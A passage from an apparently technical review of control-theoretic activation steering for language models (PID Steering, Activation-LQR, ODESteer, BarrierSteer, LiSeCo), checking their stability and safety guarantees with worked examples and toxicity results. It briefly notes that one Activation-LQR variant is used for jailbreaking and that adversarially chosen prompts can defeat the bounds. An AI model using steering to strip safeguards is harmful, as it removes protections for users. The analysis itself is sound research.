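the linear part is stable. An error of 0.4 shrinks to 0.38 at the next layer, while an error of 0.6 grows to 0.63 and keeps growing. A valid guarantee would have to say how small the starting error and the other disturbances must be. The linear model may also be poor between two unrelated prompts, because of the sudden jumps between stable regions.

### The layer-by-layer error plots

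Nguyen and colleagues tracked the error through a 150-layer Llama-3-style model with random weights and through the trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They plotted the inner product of the average error at each point with the initial average error. In their description, which matches the textbook pattern for PID control, the curve levels off above zero under proportional control. Adding the integral term brings it to zero after a large dip below, and adding the derivative term makes the dip smaller.

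The random network is a favourable case because its layers all come from the same distribution, which makes a steady state plausible, and 150 layers are plenty to reach one. The Qwen plot is more relevant to steering. It has about 70 measurement points, roughly two for each of the model's 36 layers, and its vertical scale runs only from 0 to 0.01, compared with −0.2 to 0.6 for the random network. The inner products are not divided by the lengths of the errors, so we can't tell from the scales which model had the larger relative error.

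An inner product of zero also doesn't mean the error is zero. If the initial error is (1, 0) and a later one is (0, 5), their inner product is 0 even though the later error is five times as large. The plots support the claim that integral action removes the part of the average error that points in the original direction. Plotting the length of the error relative to the length of the residual stream would test the stronger claim that the controller brings activations to their target.

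### Feedback on calibration prompts, fixed vectors at run time

Skifstad and colleagues object that PID Steering is effectively open loop because it computes its control signals offline. The sequential version uses feedback only while constructing the vectors. It steers a set of calibration prompts, measures their average error at the next layer, and computes the next correction from that error. It then stores the vectors and adds the same ones for every new prompt, without adjusting them to the error on that prompt.

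The error recursion shows what this loses. Suppose for simplicity that all prompts have the same Jacobian A(k), and let d be the difference between one prompt's error and the average error. Both errors receive the same correction, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

d(k+1) = A(k)d(k).

No choice of gains changes this equation. If the layers amplify d, then d grows exactly as it would without steering, even while the average error goes to zero. Half of the prompts could then end up far past the target and the other half far short of it. The stability analysis therefore describes the average over the calibration prompts, and a guarantee for a new prompt would also need a bound on d.

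In the non-sequential version, even the calibration has no feedback, because all the errors come from the unsteered model. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these errors point in broadly similar directions at all layers, so the integral term mostly strengthens the steering with depth. If the error were the same at every layer, a proportional gain of 1 and an integral gain of 0.05 would double the steering strength after 20 layers. Some of the benefit could therefore come from stronger steering in late layers, or from averaging direction estimates over several layers. A fair comparison would give ordinary steering the same strength as the PID version at each layer.

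Skifstad and colleagues built Setpoint-PID to test feedback at run time. At each layer, it measures how far the current activation lies along the steering direction, compares this with a setpoint, and computes a PID correction from the difference. They compared it with PID-AcT, the sequential form of PID Steering, on a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score was the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones. Setpoint-PID scored higher in all six models tested with both methods, but the PID-AcT figures for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B are identical in the results table, which suggests a copying error. In the other four models, Setpoint-PID scored 3.6 to 15.5 points higher.

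Feedback at run time can also make the generated text less fluent. In the toxicity tests, Setpoint-PID raised perplexity from about 9 to 192 in Llama-3.2-1B and to 376 in Qwen-2.5-3B, compared with about 13 for PID-AcT in both. The two methods also use different targets and strengths, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of feedback. One could isolate it by recording Setpoint-PID's average correction at each layer and replaying those corrections as fixed vectors on new prompts.

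*Closing the Loop* (2026) applies PID control to a model that generates music, and distinguishes a "spatial" version from a "temporal" one. The temporal controller uses feedback while the model runs to adjust the steering strength at every generation step. The steering method keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a push that is too weak has no effect. The controller's integral term accumulates the error and strengthens the push until it is large enough to have an effect.

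## Steering across layers with a linear-quadratic regulator

A PID controller responds to past and present errors, but its gains don't depend on how later layers will change a correction. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) uses a linear model of every remaining step to calculate small corrections that keep the error low. In April 2026, Skifstad and colleagues applied this classical method to language models as Activation-LQR. Their method works directly on the discrete layers and relies on local linearity instead of a differential equation.

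### How the regulator computes its gains

In a linear system, the error x changes from one layer to the next as

xₖ₊₁ = Aₖxₖ + uₖ,

where the matrix Aₖ describes the layer and uₖ is the correction. In one dimension, Aₖ is a single number aₖ. The regulator minimizes a total cost: at every layer, q times the squared error plus r times the squared correction, and at the end, a weight times the squared final error. Raising q gives stronger corrections, and raising r gives gentler ones.

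The calculation runs backwards. The last correction affects only the final error, so it is easy to choose. This gives the cost of entering the last layer with any particular error, which is what one needs to choose the correction before it, and so on back to the first layer. If pₖ times the squared error is the lowest possible cost from layer k onwards, the recursion is

Kₖ = pₖ₊₁aₖ / (r + pₖ₊₁) and pₖ = q + r pₖ₊₁aₖ² / (r + pₖ₊₁),

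and the best correction is uₖ = −Kₖxₖ.

Suppose there are two layers, each of which doubles the error, and all the weights are 1. Then:

- **Final error:** p₃ = 1.
- **Second layer:** K₂ = 2/2 = 1 and p₂ = 1 + 4/2 = 3.
- **First layer:** K₁ = 6/4 = 1.5 and p₁ = 1 + 12/4 = 4.

An error of 1 doubles to 2 in the first layer, and a correction of −1.5 reduces it to 0.5. The second layer doubles it to 1, and a correction of −0.5 brings it back to 0.5. The total cost is 4, which matches p₁. Without corrections it would be 21. A controller that optimized only one layer ahead would use a gain of 1 both times, for a total cost of 5.

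The first gain is larger than the second because the first correction prevents an error that the next layer would double. If the second layer halved errors, the first gain would be only 1.06. The gains depend on the layers, not the error, so one can compute them in advance, but the corrections still respond to the error measured at each layer.

### From a language model to a linear system

Transformer layers are nonlinear, so Skifstad and colleagues linearize them around a nominal trajectory, which consists of the average activation at each layer over a set of prompts. Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian at that average. Linearization is common in robotics, but the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that a controller designed this way may perform badly, or even destabilize the system, if the state strays far from the nominal trajectory.

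The target is a certain strength of a feature, such as truthfulness. Let vₖ be the usual difference-in-means steering vector for that feature at layer k, scaled to length 1. The feature strength of an activation z is its component along vₖ. The target strength is λ times the distance between the two means, and the user chooses λ. If the strength is 2 and the target is 5, the error αₖ is 3, and the nearest activation that meets the target is z + 3vₖ. The controller then adds

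uₖ = αₖKₖvₖ

to the layer's output.

The vector Kₖvₖ is the same for every prompt, so feedback changes the strength of the steering but not its direction. If the penalty on control effort is small, Kₖ is close to Aₖ, and the correction almost exactly cancels the error that would otherwise remain after the layer.

Activation-LQR computes the gains once and reuses them for every prompt and every generated token. It measures and corrects only the last token, although a variant for jailbreaking corrects every token. In Llama-3-8B, the stored gain matrices took 2 GB, and generation slowed from 47 to 34 tokens per second. For a single fixed feature, one could store the vector Kₖvₖ for each layer instead of the matrix.

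The method also requires the feature to correspond to a direction, which is not true in every model. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three models that control robots. In two of them, a few directions separated normal inputs from disturbed ones, such as images from a shifted camera, and steering worked well. In the third, the separation and the effect of steering were both much weaker.

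### The tracking bound

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the activation can be from the nominal trajectory. Let δzₖ be this deviation before layer k, and suppose that the controller applies the correction −Kₖδzₖ. Layer and correction together then multiply small deviations by the closed-loop matrix Âₖ = Aₖ − Kₖ. If Φ(k, j) is the product of these matrices from layer j to layer k − 1, the theorem states that

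‖δzₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k, 1)‖ ‖δz₁‖ + Σᵢ ‖Φ(k, i+1)‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δzᵢ‖²),

where the sum runs over all earlier layers i.

The first term is the initial deviation, stretched or shrunk by the closed-loop matrices. The sum adds the errors that arise at each layer, each multiplied by the closed-loop matrices of the later layers.

One source of error, εᵢ, arises because the average trajectory is not the path of any real forward pass. For example, the layer x + 0.1x² maps activations of 1 and 3 to 1.1 and 3.9, which average 2.5. But it maps their average, 2, to 2.4, so εᵢ is 0.1. The other source is the layer's curvature, which the Jacobian leaves out. Lᵢ bounds how fast the Jacobian changes near the nominal trajectory, and the resulting error grows with the square of the deviation from that trajectory.

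The right-hand side contains only earlier deviations, so one can calculate the bound layer by layer. This avoids the circular argument in the analysis of PID Steering. But the square means that the bound can either settle or explode. Suppose that every closed-loop matrix halves deviations, every L is 1 and every ε has length 0.05. A deviation of size e then leads to one of at most

0.5e + 0.05 + 0.5e².

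If the starting deviation is 0.8, the bound falls to 0.28 after nine layers and eventually to 0.11. If it is 1, the bound exceeds 100 after nine layers. The bound settles for starting deviations below about 0.89 and keeps growing for those above it. If ε were larger than 0.125, the bound would grow from any starting point. In general, if the closed-loop matrices shrink deviations by a factor q, the bound can settle only if 2Lε is at most (1 − q)².

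The regulator helps keep the matrix products small. In the linear model, the remaining cost falls at every layer, even if the layers alone would stretch errors. In the two-layer example, this cost falls from 4 to 0.75 to 0.25. But the error stays at 0.5 through the second layer, so the cost falls there only because the weight p does. A bound that shrinks in a norm based on such changing weights may therefore not shrink in ordinary distance.

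### The controller in the theorem and the controller in use

The theorem assumes feedback on the whole deviation, but Activation-LQR measures only the deviation along vₖ. If the nominal trajectory has the target feature strength, the closed-loop matrix is Aₖ − Kₖvₖvₖᵀ. For example, suppose a layer multiplies every deviation by 1.5 and the gain is 1 in every direction. Full feedback would halve all deviations at each layer, while feedback along vₖ would halve only the deviation in that direction and let the others grow by 50%. After ten layers, the deviation along vₖ would be 0.1% of its original size, and the others would be 58 times as large.

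Full feedback would be a bad way to steer text, though, because the deviation from an average trajectory includes everything that distinguishes one prompt from another. Removing it would erase the prompt's content, so a useful controller has to leave most of it in place. The theorem still holds with the corrected matrix, but its products then include all the stretching in directions the controller doesn't correct. A second result bounds the error in feature strength alone, but that bound also contains the squares of the full deviations, so ordinary differences between prompts can make it large.

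The second result also assumes that the nominal trajectory has the target strength at every layer. An average trajectory has a fixed strength at each layer, which may not match the λ the user chooses. Shifting the trajectory along vₖ can make them match, but may also move it further from a real forward pass and increase ε.

Context causes another mismatch, because the last token's layer map depends on the earlier tokens. A new prompt therefore changes both the map and the activation that enters it. The quadratic term cannot account for the change in the map, because the two maps differ even when δz is zero. One could include this difference in ε, but a guarantee would then need a bound on ε for every prompt the model might receive.

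### Similar Jacobians and linearization error

To justify reusing the gains, Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians from 50 prompts at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. A singular value decomposition splits a Jacobian into input directions, the output directions to which it sends them, and the factors by which it stretches them (the singular values). For two Jacobians W and X, the similarity score is

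sim(W, X) = ‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ U_X Σ_X‖_* / (‖Σ_W‖_F ‖Σ_X‖_F),

where U contains the leading output directions and Σ the corresponding singular values. The norm in the numerator is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if the leading output directions and their relative strengths match, and 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular.

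For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. It was always well above the score for random matrices. Skifstad and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama and Qwen models. When they mixed computer code with Japanese text or adversarial prompts, Jacobians from different groups were less alike than those within a group, but still clearly related.

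These scores show that a layer tends to write changes in similar directions for different prompts, but not that one gain matrix suits all prompts, because the scores do not depend on input directions. In one dimension, a layer that multiplies errors by 2 and one that multiplies them by −2 have a similarity of 1. The gain of 1.5 from the earlier example reduces the first multiplier to 0.5 but turns the second into −3.5. Residual layers with small updates do not reverse directions, but two of them could still have a high score while amplifying different input directions.

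The score can also be high because of a single shared direction. Suppose each Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and nine of 1. If the two Jacobians share their strongest output direction, and the other nine directions of the first are perpendicular to those of the second, the score is 100/109, or 0.92. This possibility matters because Skifstad and colleagues found that a few directions dominated the Jacobians.

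Their score adapts a measure from *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024). The original measure also compares input directions, and it leaves out the skip connection, which otherwise adds the same identity matrix to every Jacobian. Across more than 30 language models, Aubry and colleagues found that the leading directions of a layer's Jacobians matched across tokens in trained models but not in untrained ones. This is better evidence of shared structure, but it still covers only the leading directions.

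They also report that "linearity" increases with training, by which they mean that a token's path through the layers becomes straighter. On their scale, a perfectly straight path scores 1, and a 32-layer path with steps in unrelated directions would score about 5.7. Trained models averaged 4.25, compared with 6.54 before training. A layer can move a token along a straight line and still respond nonlinearly to a change in its input.

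A layer can have identical Jacobians at two activations and still have a large linearization error between them. The earlier example of a layer with two stable states, x + 0.3(x − x³), has a slope of 0.4 at both −1 and 1. Extrapolating linearly from −1 predicts an output of −0.2 for an input of 1, but the layer returns 1 because its slope rises to 1.3 in between. Quemy found that about a sixth of a typical individual step in Pythia-160M is not affine, which is another reason to measure the error directly.

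A useful measurement would compare the whole Jacobian with the nominal Jacobian along the line from the nominal activation to the steered one. If they never differ by more than Δ in norm, the linearization error is at most Δ‖δz‖, and deviations shrink, apart from the effect of ε, if q + Δ < 1. For q = 0.5, this requires Δ < 0.5. A similarity of 0.8 between leading output directions does not determine Δ.

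Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, come closer to this measurement. A full Jacobian for their video model would take up more than 30 petabytes, so they control only 64 directions, taken from differences between prompts with and without the unwanted content. Within this subspace, they compared whole Jacobians from 20 prompts and found that they differed from one another much less than random matrices do.

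That is a weak test, since independent random matrices of equal norm differ by about 1.4 times that norm. The comparison also covers only the activations of the 20 prompts, not the points between them. The reduced version's tracking bound also needs extra terms for the part of the feature outside the subspace and for the effect of the ignored directions on the 64 controlled ones. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the linear approximation may worsen for prompts an adversary selects.

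### Testing the bound on ten rollouts

Skifstad and colleagues tested their bound by taking the path of one prompt as the nominal trajectory and using LQR to steer another prompt onto it. To estimate Lᵢ, they measured the linearization error rᵢ at each layer, calculated 2‖rᵢ‖/‖δzᵢ‖², and took the largest value across their samples. The tracking errors of ten rollouts in Gemma-2-2B stayed below the resulting bound at every layer. The bound also held in the Llama and Qwen models they tested.

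They then steered a Japanese prompt onto the path of a prompt about code, and also tried adversarial prompts. Larger linearization errors made the bound looser, but the tracking remained stable. This suggests that LQR can work well even where its guarantee is too weak to be useful.

The test is easier than actual steering. It uses feedback on the full deviation and linearizes around the path it tracks, whereas the deployed controller uses feedback on one feature and reuses gains from an average trajectory. A real path also has no averaging error, so ε is zero in the test. The plots use a norm derived from the closed-loop matrices and divide by the typical activation size at each layer, so a falling curve does not by itself mean that the ordinary distance is falling.

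A more basic problem is that the constants Lᵢ are estimated from rollouts. The bound cannot fail on those same rollouts, because each Lᵢ is at least as large as the value required there. New rollouts can test whether the constants generalize, but ten are too few to reveal much about rare cases. If 5% of prompts require a larger constant, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time.

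With 59 random prompts, one can be 95% confident that the largest constant in the sample is large enough for at least 95% of prompts. Skifstad and colleagues point to more complex statistical methods for overestimating the worst case. All these methods give a probability and assume that future prompts resemble the sample. An attacker can search for prompts where the estimated constant is too small, so a worst-case guarantee needs a mathematical limit on each layer's curvature throughout a region of activations.

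### Local linearity in place of a differential equation

LQR also has a continuous-time version, but Activation-LQR doesn't need it. The backward recursion works for any sequence of matrices, even if layers make large updates and neighbouring layers are unrelated.

Local linearity and closeness to a differential equation are separate properties. A network can follow a smooth but highly nonlinear equation, which makes its response to a perturbation hard to predict from a Jacobian. A stack of unrelated matrices is exactly linear but far from any smooth equation. Aubry and colleagues found that training strengthens the match between leading directions most in neighbouring layers. Neighbouring layers would also be similar if the network followed a smooth equation, but two layers can share their leading directions and still compute quite different functions.

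A continuous-depth limit would not make the tracking bound tighter either. If a network with N layers has updates of size 1/N, then L and ε both shrink like 1/N, but so does 1 − q, the amount by which each layer can reduce the deviation. Both sides of the condition 2Lε ≤ (1 − q)² then shrink like 1/N². Adding layers therefore does not make the condition easier to satisfy, because the smaller nonlinearity in each layer accumulates over more layers.

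One can test local linearity on a trained model by perturbing an activation and comparing the next layer's output with the linear prediction. Papernotes' *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) summarizes a study that fitted linear models with only 32 dimensions to how interventions propagate through GPT-2's layers. The linear models were more accurate for larger versions of GPT-2, and multi-layer interventions planned with them outperformed simpler rules. But each linear model describes responses near one context, while Activation-LQR applies the same gains to every prompt.

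## Steering within one layer by following a differential equation

PID Steering and Activation-LQR try to control an activation's path through the layers. ODESteer, which Zhao and colleagues published in February 2026, instead moves the activation at a single layer along the solution of a differential equation they designed. Its success is therefore not evidence that the transformer's own layers follow a differential equation. The method needs only labelled activations from one layer, and it could be applied just as well to a network without residual connections.

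### From a steering vector to a barrier function

ODESteer's equation is da/dt = v(a), where a is the activation, v the steering vector and time the steering strength. Ordinary steering at strength T takes a single Euler step. To choose v, Zhao and colleagues use the barrier function

h(a) = log p₊(a) − log p₋(a),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probability densities of activations from wanted and unwanted examples. It is positive where wanted activations are denser and negative where unwanted ones are. The steering direction is the gradient of h, along which h rises fastest.

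The usual difference in means is a special case. Suppose that both densities are Gaussian with identity covariance, which means a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Each log density is then a constant minus half the squared distance to its mean, and the constants cancel:

h(a) = ½‖a − μ₋‖² − ½‖a − μ₊‖² = (μ₊ − μ₋)·a − ½(‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²).

The squared length of a also cancels, so h is linear and its gradient is μ₊ − μ₋ everywhere. The boundary h = 0 lies halfway between the means. In the earlier example, the means were (2.0, 1.0) for harmless requests and (1.0, 1.5) for harmful ones, so h(a) = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.875. The activation (1.2, 1.9) has h = −0.625. Adding the steering vector at strength 0.4 raises h to −0.125, which is still on the harmful side, and a strength of 0.5 moves the activation exactly to the boundary.

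If the two Gaussians share some other covariance Σ, the gradient is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which is also constant but usually points in a different direction. If their covariances differ, h is curved and the best direction depends on the activation. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, estimate h without assuming Gaussians, but they give the same direction for every activation.

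### The algorithm

ODESteer allows the direction to vary by fitting a curved barrier function:

1. Collect the last token's activation at one layer for wanted and unwanted examples, and rescale each activation to length 1.
2. Turn each one into 8,000 random quadratic features. An activation with 4,096 entries has more than eight million products of two entries, and this step compresses them.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these features φ(a). This gives h(a) = w·φ(a) + b.
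4. When the model runs, take ten Euler steps of size T/10 along the gradient of h, recomputing the gradient at every step and scaling it to length 1.

Because the direction has length 1, T is the length of the path. Zhao and colleagues used T values of 4 to 6 at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B and 20 to 23 at layer 15 of Falcon-7B. They steered every newly generated token.

They describe this as feedback control because the direction depends on the current activation. But all ten steps happen before the next layer runs, so the feedback acts only on h and cannot correct for anything the later layers do.

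The many small steps also matter less than the curved barrier. On a test of truthful and informative answers, a single step with the curved barrier gave 81–88% of ODESteer's improvement over a linear probe, depending on the model. Replacing Euler's method with a more accurate solver added at most 0.6 percentage points to the score. Most of the benefit therefore comes from adapting the direction to each activation, which does not require a differential equation.

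### What an increasing barrier function guarantees

Zhao and colleagues state that if h increases everywhere along the equation's solutions, every solution eventually enters the region h ≥ 0 and remains there. The second part is correct, because h would have to fall for a solution to leave. The first part does not follow. A counterexample in two dimensions is

h(x, y) = y⁴ − y² − e^(−x) − 0.5.

This function always increases with x, so its gradient is never zero and following it always increases h. The desired region exists, since h = 10.5 at (0, 2). But a solution that starts at (0, 0), where h = −1.5, moves along the x-axis forever while h rises towards −0.5, so it never reaches that region. Solutions that start with y between about −0.7 and 0.7 also never reach it.

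Zhao and colleagues credit their statement to earlier work on barrier functions, including a survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), *Control Barrier Functions*. The condition in that survey is different:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Inside the region, h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches the edge. Outside, h must rise at a rate that depends on how far below zero it is. The counterexample violates this condition, because the rate falls to zero while h is still near −0.5. Besides the non-zero gradient at the region's edge, Ames and colleagues require a controller with a finite Lipschitz constant near every state.

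*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves that the region is asymptotically stable only if the region is compact (closed and bounded) or solutions exist for all time. Even then, a solution may approach the region without ever reaching it. With α(h) = h, for example, h could follow −e^(−t).

h needs a positive minimum rate of increase to guarantee that it reaches zero by a certain time. If h starts at −2 and rises by at least 0.5 per unit of time while it is negative, it reaches zero within 4 units. A rate that is continuous and positive everywhere on a compact set has such a minimum there.

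ODESteer rescales activations before computing features, so its barrier function h depends only on an activation's direction. If the gradient takes the rescaling into account, it is perpendicular to the activation, and the exact solution stays on a sphere, which is a compact set. A smooth function on a sphere has a highest and a lowest point, and its gradient along the sphere is zero at both. The condition that h increases everywhere therefore cannot hold.

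Zhao and colleagues prove only that h increases "almost everywhere". They incorrectly argue that the gradient can vanish only if the weights w or the derivatives of the features are zero. For example, h(a) = a² − 2a has the weights 1 and −2, and its features a² and a have the derivatives 2 and 1 at a = 1, but its gradient there is zero. Such points are rare, but some are local maxima, and a solution that follows the gradient can climb to one and stop. If h is below zero there, the solution gets stuck outside the region.

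A correct guarantee would require that T is large enough and that the gradient is nonzero at every point on the sphere where h is between its starting value and zero. Zhao and colleagues do not check these conditions, but they plotted h for 100 unwanted activations from a truthfulness benchmark and found that it rose consistently, which is good evidence that it rises for typical inputs. A simpler safeguard is to compute h after the last step and continue if it is still negative.

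An activation can also have a high value of h and still be unusual. For one-dimensional Gaussians with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, h(a) = 2a. At a = 10, h is 20, but the activation is nine standard deviations from the wanted mean of 1. ODESteer's rescaling removes the effect of length, but the direction can still become unusual. Zhao and colleagues found that text quality could deteriorate when T was too large.

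### What finite steps preserve

Euler steps follow the solution exactly when h is linear. When h is curved, a step of length s along the gradient raises h by at least

s‖∇h‖ − ½Ks²,

where ∇h is the gradient at the start of the step and K is the gradient's Lipschitz constant. A step shorter than 2‖∇h‖/K therefore always increases h. Near a maximum the gradient shrinks, but ODESteer's steps keep the same length, so they can overshoot.

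For example, h(a) = 0.04 − a² is non-negative between −0.2 and 0.2. With T = 5, each of the ten steps has length 0.5. An activation at 0.1 starts inside this region, but the first step takes it to −0.4, the second returns it to 0.1, and it keeps alternating between the two. It ends up inside only if the number of steps is even.

Because each step is straight, it also moves the activation off the sphere. If every step is perpendicular to the current activation, a single step adds T² to its squared length, while ten equal steps add T²/10 in total. When steering within one layer, the designer can reduce both errors by taking more, smaller steps, which is impossible when the steps are the layers of a finished model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with 1 to 20 steps, performance improved slightly at first and then levelled off.

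The steps are also fixed if they are the tokens of the generated text. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, train neural networks as barrier functions and apply them at one token after another. They assume that the controller can freely choose the step u from the previous token's activation to the current one. Whenever the barrier function b is negative at the current activation aₜ, their method makes the smallest change to u that satisfies

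∇b(aₜ)·u + αb(aₜ) ≥ 0,

where α is now a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. If b is linear and the previous activation was safe, the corrected one is safe too. If b is curved, this can fail. Let b(a) = a² − 1, so that activations between −1 and 1 are unsafe, and let α = 1. Suppose the activation jumps from −1.1 to 0.5. The slope of b at 0.5 is 1, the step is 1.6 and b is −0.75, so the left-hand side is 0.85. The condition holds and the method makes no correction, although 0.5 is unsafe. It treats b as rising because the activation has already passed the middle of the unsafe region.

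Tran and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that their model of the motion is accurate over a single step. That is a strong assumption, since a new token can change the activation greatly. Their guarantee also depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. The training labels make this difficult because they mark every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, including any harmless opening words.

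### When later layers move the activation

ODESteer's guarantee ends at the layer it steers. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the layers come afterwards, and they also draw in information from the prompt's tokens, which ODESteer does not steer. Xu and colleagues prove that when disturbances are small, a barrier function still makes the state settle in a slightly larger region. Their result covers disturbances that act while the state follows the equation, so it does not apply to the later layers, which act after ODESteer has finished.

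Suppose that the safe region is x ≥ 0 at two successive layers, and that an activation at the first is (−0.5, 2). Steering it along the gradient of h = x with T = 1 moves it to (0.5, 2), which is safe. The next layer then maps (x, y) to (x − 0.4y, y), which takes the steered activation to (−0.3, 2), outside the safe region. Steering still helped, since the unsteered activation would have ended up further outside, at (−1.3, 2).

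To be safe after the second layer, the activation must satisfy x ≥ 0.4y at the first, which requires T = 1.3 in this case. If two such layers follow, the condition becomes x ≥ 0.8y, which requires T = 2.1. A barrier function at one layer can therefore guarantee safety at the output only if it accounts for every layer in between. Zhao and colleagues' framework allows this in principle, because h can be a learned score of the model's final output minus a threshold. But the guarantee depends on how accurately that score predicts the effect of the remaining layers.

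### Linear semantic control

Another solution is to check the activation again at later layers. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) does this with linear semantic control, or LiSeCo. A linear probe trained at each layer estimates the probability that the text is, for example, toxic. The controller intervenes only if the estimate exceeds a threshold p, and then moves the activation to the nearest point where the estimate equals p.

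Cheng and colleagues start from the optimal control problem of finding the smallest corrections that satisfy the probes at all layers, accounting for how each correction affects later layers. They cannot solve this exactly because the layers are too nonlinear, so they drop the layer dynamics and treat each layer separately. The corrections may then be larger in total than necessary, but every probe is still satisfied because the controller measures the activation that actually arrives at each layer.

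If the probe's estimate is 1/(1 + e^(w·x)), the correction is

θ = (log(1/p − 1) − w·x) w / ‖w‖².

For the activation (−0.5, 2) from the previous example, with w = (2, 0) and p = 0.1, the probe estimates a toxicity probability of 0.73. The correction moves the activation to (1.1, 2), where the estimate is 0.1. The next layer moves it to (0.3, 2), which raises the estimate to 0.35 if that layer has the same probe. The controller then moves the activation back to (1.1, 2).

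The current version of LiSeCo keeps the probe's estimate within a chosen range instead of below a threshold, and steers all layers after layer 8, where the probes' accuracy levels off. It guarantees that the estimate at each of these layers is in the range immediately after the correction. This holds for every prompt whenever w is not zero, without assuming small updates, local linearity or a differential equation. The guarantee does not cover the estimate between one correction and the next.

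Cheng and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding "in probability", where the probability is the probe's estimate p, not the share of prompts for which the method works. Concluding that at most a fraction p of the outputs will be toxic requires assuming that the probe is right about the corrected activations. The guarantee does not account for the probe's errors, and in the paper's first version the toxicity probes averaged only 86–90% validation accuracy.

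Even if the probe were accurate on ordinary text, its estimates could be wrong for corrected activations. Suppose that exactly 1% of ordinary activations with an estimate of 0.01 lead to toxic text. A corrected activation has the same estimate only because the controller moved it there, and it may keep other features of toxic text that the probe ignores. In the first version's tests, p was an upper bound on the share of toxic outputs in Mistral-7B but not in Llama-3-8B or Pythia-6.9B. The rank correlation between the probes' estimates and the scores of an independent toxicity classifier was 0.38 in Mistral, 0.20 in Llama and 0.06 in Pythia.

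Cheng and colleagues prove that control of the activation would carry over to the text if, for every possible activation, the probe's estimate equaled the score that the final output receives after the remaining layers. They acknowledge that this rarely holds. Safety would need only the weaker condition that every activation the probe accepts leads to acceptable text. But this too has to hold for the unusual activations that steering can produce, which the probe's training data may not cover.

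Their experiments on switching from English to Spanish show how large the gap can be. With Gemma 2B, a separate classifier put the average probability that the output was Spanish at 0.91 on prompts like the training data but 0.29 on computer code, even though the guarantee about the probe's estimate held in both cases.

With Llama 8B, the average probability was 0.99 when the controller steered all layers from layer 8 onwards, 0.78 when it steered only a middle layer, and 0.40 when it steered only the last. The last-layer figure may be low because the smallest change that satisfies a probe has little effect on which token comes next. Later layers cannot be the cause, since none come after the last layer to undo the correction.

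## From controlled activations to controlled text

Bringing every activation to its target changes the text as intended only if the target corresponds to the right property. Skifstad and colleagues define their toxicity direction as the difference between the mean activations for prompts with a toxicity rating of at most 0.1 and prompts rated at least 0.8. The direction distinguishes mild input from abusive input, but the user cares about the output. A model about to answer an abusive message calmly may still represent the message as abusive, and the controller would then change an activation that was leading to a good reply. The model can also write a polite insult while its activation looks mild along this direction.

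### One target, different effects

The same target can affect some concepts much more than others. Skifstad and colleagues gave a model the opening "Once upon a time" 500 times and had another language model judge whether each continuation was about a chosen concept. In one test, they steered towards football and church together, with the same relative target strength λ for both:

| λ | Texts about football | Texts about church |
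|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 47% |
| 2.5 | 90% | 62% |

At λ = 1, football appeared more than three times as often as church. The two corrections may have interfered with each other, but the effect of λ also varied between concepts when the team steered towards one concept at a time. A bound on the error in feature strength is therefore little help in predicting how often a concept will appear, unless one measures the response for that concept.

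Readers also want more than the right topic. One steered story begins with a puppy named Poodle but turns into a description of dogs' coats after two sentences. A judge that checks only whether the text is about dogs would count the story as a success.

The same λ also affects models differently. On highly toxic prompts, Setpoint-PID with λ = 2 made the text of five of the six models tested much more repetitive. Their share of distinct word pairs dropped from 62–69% to 9–29%. In the sixth, Qwen-2.5-14B, it fell only from 76% to 60%.

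### Toxicity according to three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested PID Steering on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for measuring how often models continue with toxic text. Three automatic judges rated the continuations, a small classifier and two language models:

| Judge | Gemma-2-2B, before → after | Llama-3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 4.17% → 0.51% | 5.80% → 0.72% |
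| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.42% → 2.90% | 15.00% → 4.36% |
| QVQ-72B | 14.17% → 3.40% | 15.81% → 4.90% |

The improvement was large by all three judges' ratings, but its size varied. The number of texts flagged by the classifier fell about eightfold in both steered models, while the numbers flagged by the language-model judges fell three- to fivefold. For Llama-3-8B, the classifier flagged 39% as many texts as the Llama judge before steering and only 17% as many afterwards. This may be because steering removes the most obvious toxicity first and leaves a larger share of the kind that the classifier misses.

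This also matters for the results of Skifstad and colleagues and Eshraghi and colleagues, who use the same classifier. If it flagged 17% as many texts as the Llama judge in every test, a toxicity rate of 0.12% would correspond to about 0.7% according to that judge. This would still be a large reduction from 15%, but several times the reported rate.

The test also measured the side effects of steering. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 13.98 to 15.22, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than one point.

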